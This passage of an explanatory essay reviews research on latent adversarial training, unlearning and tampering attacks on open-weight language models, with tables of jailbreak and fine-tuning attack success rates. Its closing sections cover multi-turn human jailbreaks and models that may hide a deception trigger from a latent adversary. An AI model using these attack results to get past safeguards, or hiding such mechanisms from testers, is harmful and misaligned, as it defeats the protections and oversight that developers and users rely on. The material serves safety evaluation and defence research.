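Che and colleagues got a less favorable result when they compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. To compute their unlearning score, they subtract the drop in general usefulness from the drop in the WMDP biology score, then divide by the largest possible drop, which is the distance from the original score to random guessing. A perfect method would score 1. The table gives five rows of their results. Representation rerouting (also called circuit breaking) trains the model so that its activations on dangerous text are at right angles to the original ones. Fluency is the score on the conversation test MT-Bench.

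| Model | WMDP before attack | WMDP after best tampering attack | Fluency | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

RMU did worse with LAT than without it, both in its unlearning score and after the best tampering attack. But the attack added about the same amount to both models (0.31 and 0.32). The LAT model ended higher because it had unlearned less before the attack. This also explains its lower unlearning score, which can't be due to a greater loss of general usefulness because the LAT model kept slightly more of it.

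The two experiments differ in several ways. The last two rows below put Che and colleagues' scores on Sheshadri and colleagues' measure.

| | Sheshadri and colleagues | Che and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| Unlearning methods | RMU and gradient ascent | RMU |
| Subjects | Biology and cybersecurity | Biology |
| Attack | Retraining on two examples | The most effective of several tampering attacks, with up to 400 examples |
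| Results come from | The average of three runs | The best of eight checkpoints |
| Gap closed without LAT | 74.7% | About 70% |
| Gap closed with LAT | 59.9% | About 84% |

Differences in attack strength may explain much of the disagreement. LAT could slow relearning enough to help against an attacker with two examples, but not against one who has hundreds and can choose the best of several methods. Tuning may also contribute, since Che and colleagues list the same main settings for RMU with and without LAT, and Sheshadri and colleagues had found LAT sensitive to its settings.

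Later, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit from LAT. They applied circuit breaking with and without it to a model of their own. The two versions performed about equally well overall, though the one with LAT tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better. Both lost their protection when fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text.

### How quickly unlearning comes undone

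Apart from TAR, every method Che and colleagues tested ended with a WMDP score of at least 0.57 after the best tampering attack. They report that 16 steps of fine-tuning are enough to reverse state-of-the-art unlearning, although their list of settings includes a few attacks of 25 or 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on text from biology papers chosen for being harmless raised the score by more than 25 points. One such step can't teach a model much about dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been there, as Jain and colleagues' wrapper finding would predict.

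TAR was the exception, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its score by more than 10 points. But its fluency had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12, so Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable". A model with such low fluency is of little use to anyone, including an attacker. Their version of TAR used shorter simulated attacks and fewer updates than the original, which might explain part of the loss of fluency.

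### TamperBench

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, including Casper, avoided that doubt in *TamperBench* (2026) by testing the weights that each defense's developers had released. They ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, including LAT and TAR versions of Llama-3-8B. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. Without this limit, some attacked models looked very harmful but had lost most of their ability.

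A grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Hossain and colleagues found that the defenses generally failed to reduce harmfulness after tampering. They name TAR and one other method as partial exceptions, but not LAT.

TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. It also lowered the MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. About 8 points of that loss came from failures to answer in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. So TAR's damage to general ability isn't due only to Che and colleagues' settings.

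Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

Some defenses did help against a much weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its data harmful, then tuned two defenses against it. On Qwen3-8B, a defense called Booster cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, although results on other models were weaker. Such defenses could be useful to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, because it can limit the number of steps and screen the data, while the developer of a downloadable model can't do either. Against the full-strength attack, the tuned defenses still left scores of at least 0.82.

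These results are much worse than the literature on defenses suggests. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and others, which observed that developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defense, the best resist only several hundred. Developers may search less hard for attacks that break their own defenses. The 40 settings that Hossain and colleagues tried for each attack are closer to what a real attacker would do.

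### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The main alternative is to stop the model from ever learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. One version of the filter removed everything flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

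The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text related to threats, more than ten times as much as the best defenses applied after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either. That makes sense if the attacker has to teach the subject from scratch instead of uncovering what the model already knows.

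In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is still not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than compute. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover fairly harmless material.

Filtering can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking, with or without LAT, made the models fail to use such information, even when they were given the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering also improved resistance to prompts containing worked examples and to attacks on the latents. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

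The experiments also used small models with no chat training, and multiple-choice questions only roughly measure whether a model could help someone cause harm. Filtering requires a new pretraining run, so it can't repair an existing model.

Filtering pretraining data probably doesn't prevent every kind of failure, either. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes less resistant to attacks than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Deception is more like a tendency than a body of facts, so a developer worried about it would still need a way to change the model's behavior.

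## Does withstanding internal attacks protect against failures nobody foresaw?

To change a tendency such as deception, developers still depend on training, and they need its effects to reach inputs they have never tried. The simplest reason to expect this of LAT is a containment argument. Let x be a harmful request that the model refuses, and x′ an unknown jailbreak for the same request. If the latents of x′ lie within ε of the latents of x, then the adversary can choose the disturbance f(x′) − f(x), which turns one set of latents into the other. Its worst attack is therefore at least as damaging as the jailbreak:

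$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le\epsilon\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),y\big)\;\ge\;L\big(g(f(x')),y\big)$$

A model that behaves well under the worst disturbance then also withstands the jailbreak, even though nobody has found it yet.

The earlier toy model, with latents (x, 0.5) and a refusal score of 2a + b, shows how this protection can fail. At x = 1, the worst disturbance of length 0.5 lowers the score from 2.5 to 1.38. If the model refuses whenever the score is above 1.3, it withstands every latent attack up to that length. But the input x = −1 moves the latents from (1, 0.5) to (−1, 0.5), a distance of 2, and the score falls to −1.5, so the model complies.

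Raising ε to 2 would bring this input within the bound. But the worst disturbance of that length lowers the score to 2.5 − 2√5, or about −1.97, so the model would have to withstand a worse disturbance than the one this input causes. Inputs such as x = −2 would still be outside the bound.

In language models, the adversary adds one vector to each token of the original request, but many jailbreaks add tokens. The two sets of latents then have different shapes, so no disturbance can turn one exactly into the other. The inequality also concerns the worst disturbance, which a gradient search may miss.

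### States that no input can reach

The opposite worry is that training is wasted on latent states that never occur. In the toy model, the second latent, b, is always 0.5, so a refusal score of 5b would stay at 2.5 whatever the input. Yet a latent adversary with a bound of 0.5 could reduce that score to 0, a much larger drop than it could cause in 2a + b. Training against that adversary would therefore favor 2a + b, even though the input x = −1 defeats that rule.

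Keeping each latent within its range on real inputs, much as Casper and colleagues do, would fix this case, because the second latent couldn't move. But a range excludes only extreme values, not combinations of ordinary values that never occur together.

Casper and colleagues nevertheless count the adversary's extra freedom as an advantage. Casper has suggested that attacks using this freedom may still be informative, because a successful tampering attack probably exploits existing circuitry for the harmful behavior, and some rare input might trigger the same circuitry. If training removes that circuitry, the rare input becomes harmless even if its latents lie far outside the bound. This argument assumes that internal attacks and unforeseen inputs work through the same circuitry, and only experiments can show whether they do.

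There is also some theory. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied a simplified transformer that sees N worked examples of a linear regression and predicts the answer to a new case. In training, an adversary moves the embedding of each example by up to ε. In testing, an attacker moves the last M examples themselves by up to ρ. Fu and Wang proved that

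$$\text{risk}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σs are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε makes the fraction smaller. Fu and Wang take this as the explanation of why disturbing embeddings protects real language models against jailbreaks.

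That is more than the proof shows. An upper limit on the risk can fall while the risk stays the same, and the O(1) term doesn't shrink as ε grows. The singular values are those of the trained matrix, so they may also change with ε. In their main experiments on six real language models, Fu and Wang kept ε at 0.05. They tested a different implication, that evening out the singular values should help, and got mixed results. Evening them out raised Vicuna-7B's score for useful answers from 36.7% to 65.1% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 45.7% to 29.7%.

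*MixAT* offers more practical evidence on whether real jailbreaks fall outside the bound. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B in several ways and tested each version with direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak. They counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded.

| Training | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 90% |
| Disturbed embeddings of the original requests | 82.5% |
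| Rephrased requests without disturbances | 70% |
| Both of these, in separate batches | 37.5% |
| Disturbed embeddings of original and rephrased requests | 25% |

Disturbing the original requests cut the success rate of GCG, which appends tokens to a request, from 47.5% to 7.5%. But PAIR, which rewrites the request, succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 67.5% before. Adding disturbances around rephrased requests helped much more. We would expect this if rewritten requests lie outside the region that the original disturbances cover. The test used only 40 requests, so the last two rows differ by five requests.

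LAT did better than embedding training alone. Attacks succeeded on 40% of requests to the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, but on 67.5% of requests to a version that the *MixAT* researchers trained with the public code.

### Can tampering attacks predict input attacks?

Che and colleagues examined whether input attacks and tampering attacks exploit related weaknesses. They saved eight checkpoints from each of their eight unlearning methods and added a released TAR model, making 65 models in total. They tried to restore the models' unlearned biology knowledge with five input attacks, which stood in for unforeseen attacks, and six tampering attacks.

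Each attack had to find one change that worked for every question. An attack that can tailor its change to each question might make a model produce the right answer even if that answer isn't stored in the model.

Principal component analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Here, three components explained 89% of the variation in attack success. If the 11 attacks had varied equally and independently, three components would have explained about 27%. Some of the pattern may be trivial, because a checkpoint from early in training has forgotten little, so there is little for any attack to restore. Che and colleagues reduced this effect by weighting models with better unlearning scores more heavily.

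Tampering attacks that perturbed the embeddings or latents, deleted the least important weights, or fine-tuned the model on harmless text tended to succeed on the same models as the input attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers was much stronger, and the better of two such attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute supplied a harder test, an input attack that the researchers building the defenses could not see. Fine-tuning was at least as effective as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, but deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text still had some predictive value.

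Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can give a conservative estimate of what input attacks might achieve. But a conservative estimate is useful only if it is close to the truth. An attack that fully restored the knowledge in every model would never underestimate the risk, but it would not help distinguish a good defense from a bad one.

Their results come fairly close to this. The best checkpoints from the seven methods other than TAR scored between 0.27 and 0.39 on the biology questions after the best input attack, and between 0.57 and 0.71 after the best tampering attack. The two scores are practically uncorrelated across these seven models. For example, representation rerouting withstood input attacks better than RMU (0.28 compared with 0.34) but did worse under tampering (0.66 compared with 0.57).

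Tampering attacks were more helpful in combination with input attacks. Che and colleagues used the results of a few attacks to predict how well the most successful input attack would do against a model. With four input attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77. When some of the four could be tampering attacks, it rose to 0.83. Che and colleagues tested these predictions on models from unlearning methods they had not used to fit the formula, since an evaluator may also receive a new kind of model. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average input attack's success.

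Che and colleagues think the experiment probably understates the benefit. The two strongest input attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, are so similar that the result of one largely predicts the result of the other, while a real unforeseen attack might resemble neither. But such an attack might not resemble the tampering attacks either.

All 65 models came from a single base model, and checkpoints from the same training run resemble one another, so the result for 64 of 65 models is much weaker evidence than 64 independent successes would be. Attacks on the WMDP biology questions also did not strongly predict results on the UK AI Security Institute's own biology evaluation. This matters because an unforeseen failure may well involve a task that nobody tested.

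The results for jailbreaks were less clear. Among nine versions of Llama-3-8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the five input attacks, though nine models may be too few to show one. Fine-tuning still beat the best of these input attacks on eight of the nine models, but it did not generally beat Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that runs over several turns of conversation.

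### From testing to training

These findings give some support for using tampering attacks as tests, but much less for the idea that training against such attacks makes a model safer. Most of the 65 models had not been trained against tampering, and a correlation among such models may disappear once developers start to train against the test. Training against latent attacks will make them less successful, since that is its objective, but it may leave the weaknesses that prompts exploit.

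The study contains one direct comparison, and LAT made almost no difference in it. The best input attack raised the RMU model's biology score by 0.08 without LAT and by 0.07 with it. The jailbreak experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues and by Xhonneux and colleagues were more favorable, because their training reduced the success of several attacks it had not included. Those attacks were automated, and nearly all fit in a single message.

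### People broke the LAT models

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers from Scale AI attacked the released LAT version of Llama-3-8B. Casper recalled that this happened less than a month after he and his collaborators had published the model. The red teamers could only chat with the model, without access to its weights or latents. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and a language model both judged the answer harmful.

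The table compares their success with that of six automated attacks, counting a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. DERTA is another form of refusal training.

| Defense | Six automated attacks combined | Human red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The red teamers also succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against Cygnet, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for several automated attacks. Across all the defenses, about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn.

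Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly. The human red teamers had several turns and could change how random the model's answers were, and their time cost far more than the automated attacks. They also did not attack an undefended Llama 3, so it is unclear from the study how much LAT had helped. Successful attacks on the LAT model took 17.3 minutes on average, longer than for any of the other three defenses. In a survey afterward, some red teamers called it one of the hardest models they had faced, while another found it only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3.

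Even with these reservations, the result is a serious problem for Casper's safety-factor analogy, which implies that the LAT model should have had a safety margin. People also normally talk to chatbots over several turns, so this failure is much less unusual than the ones LAT was supposed to prevent.

The containment argument may explain this. A long conversation produces latents for many tokens that a single request doesn't contain, and nothing keeps those latents near the ones the adversary disturbed. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may not have considered multi-turn attacks when designing their defenses.

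Human attacks also raise doubts about the estimates from fine-tuning. On a version of Llama-3-8B that had unlearned biology knowledge through RMU, the red teamers succeeded 25.6 percentage points more often than all six automated attacks combined. Che and colleagues' own input attacks all used a single turn, so their best one may be much weaker than human attacks.

### Carlini's objection

Casper doesn't dispute that such failures will continue. In a talk later in 2024, he quoted Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on attacks against machine learning systems, who had told an earlier workshop that his field "wrote over 9,000 papers in 10 years and got nowhere." Carlini said that people working on AI safety have a harder problem and less time, and advised them to avoid problems that contain the whole adversarial-example problem, because they would fail.

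Casper agreed that developers will always miss some failures, but said he studies attacks mostly to make evaluations more rigorous. Finding a flaw can make it rarer even if nobody can eliminate that whole class of flaws. Evaluations also give people outside the company more information and more time to act before a release. They create accountability too, because a developer will find it harder to win a lawsuit if an evaluator had documented the risk that later caused harm.

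Casper applied the same reasoning to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had just vetoed, partly on the grounds that policy should follow evidence. Casper answered that requiring rigorous third-party tests is one of the best ways to get that evidence.

This reply means giving up much of the hope for training and relying on testing, which has better support. But accountability depends on what a failed test means. Fine-tuning breaks nearly every model, so a court would learn little about what a particular closed model's users could do from the fact that fine-tuning broke it too. Weaker tampering attacks whose success correlates with that of input attacks may be more informative. Che and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet clear how to turn evaluation results into recommendations.

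### Robust, or just harder to attack?

Even a model that withstands latent attacks may have learned to hide the mechanism that turns on bad behavior instead of removing it. A reader of Jermyn's post *Latent Adversarial Training* worried about this, thinking the training might make a model's internals "more encrypted".

Training can hide bad behavior without any intention on the model's part, because it favors any change to the weights that lowers the loss under attack, including changes that only make the behavior harder to find. One commenter argued that a model could actively hide its activations only if it knew what they were and could control them, which would be very difficult. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of a scheming model, but it doesn't rule out unintentional hiding.

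The toy model can illustrate this if its refusal score is replaced with a switch that gives 2.5 when the first latent is above 0.6 and −1.5 otherwise. At x = 1, a disturbance of 0.5 would flip the switch. But the score is flat around that point, so its gradient is zero and a gradient search has no direction to follow. The model passes the test but still fails on the input x = 0.5. Researchers who study image classifiers call this gradient masking.

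Gradient masking is probably not the main reason the LAT model resisted gradient-based attacks in Li and colleagues' tests. GCG and AutoPrompt, which follow gradients, succeeded on only 2.9% and 0% of requests, while people succeeded on most of them. Masking would produce that pattern, but the four automated attacks that use no gradients also did badly, succeeding on at most 5.8% of requests.

The writer of one reply, apparently Jermyn, agreed that the training would make a model's internals harder to attack, and hoped that a model could reach genuine robustness more easily than encryption. The reader answered that the internals would only have to be too obscure for the particular Surgeon used in training, and the writer accepted that this could happen. A stronger Surgeon would help, but nobody in the thread settled whether one small enough for people to understand could be strong enough.

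Jermyn's hope also depends on deception developing gradually, so that the Surgeon can find the switch before it is well hidden. A reader doubted that deception would develop gradually in more capable models. The reply conceded that this was an assumption and suggested that a model built from pretrained parts might become deceptive more suddenly than one trained from scratch.
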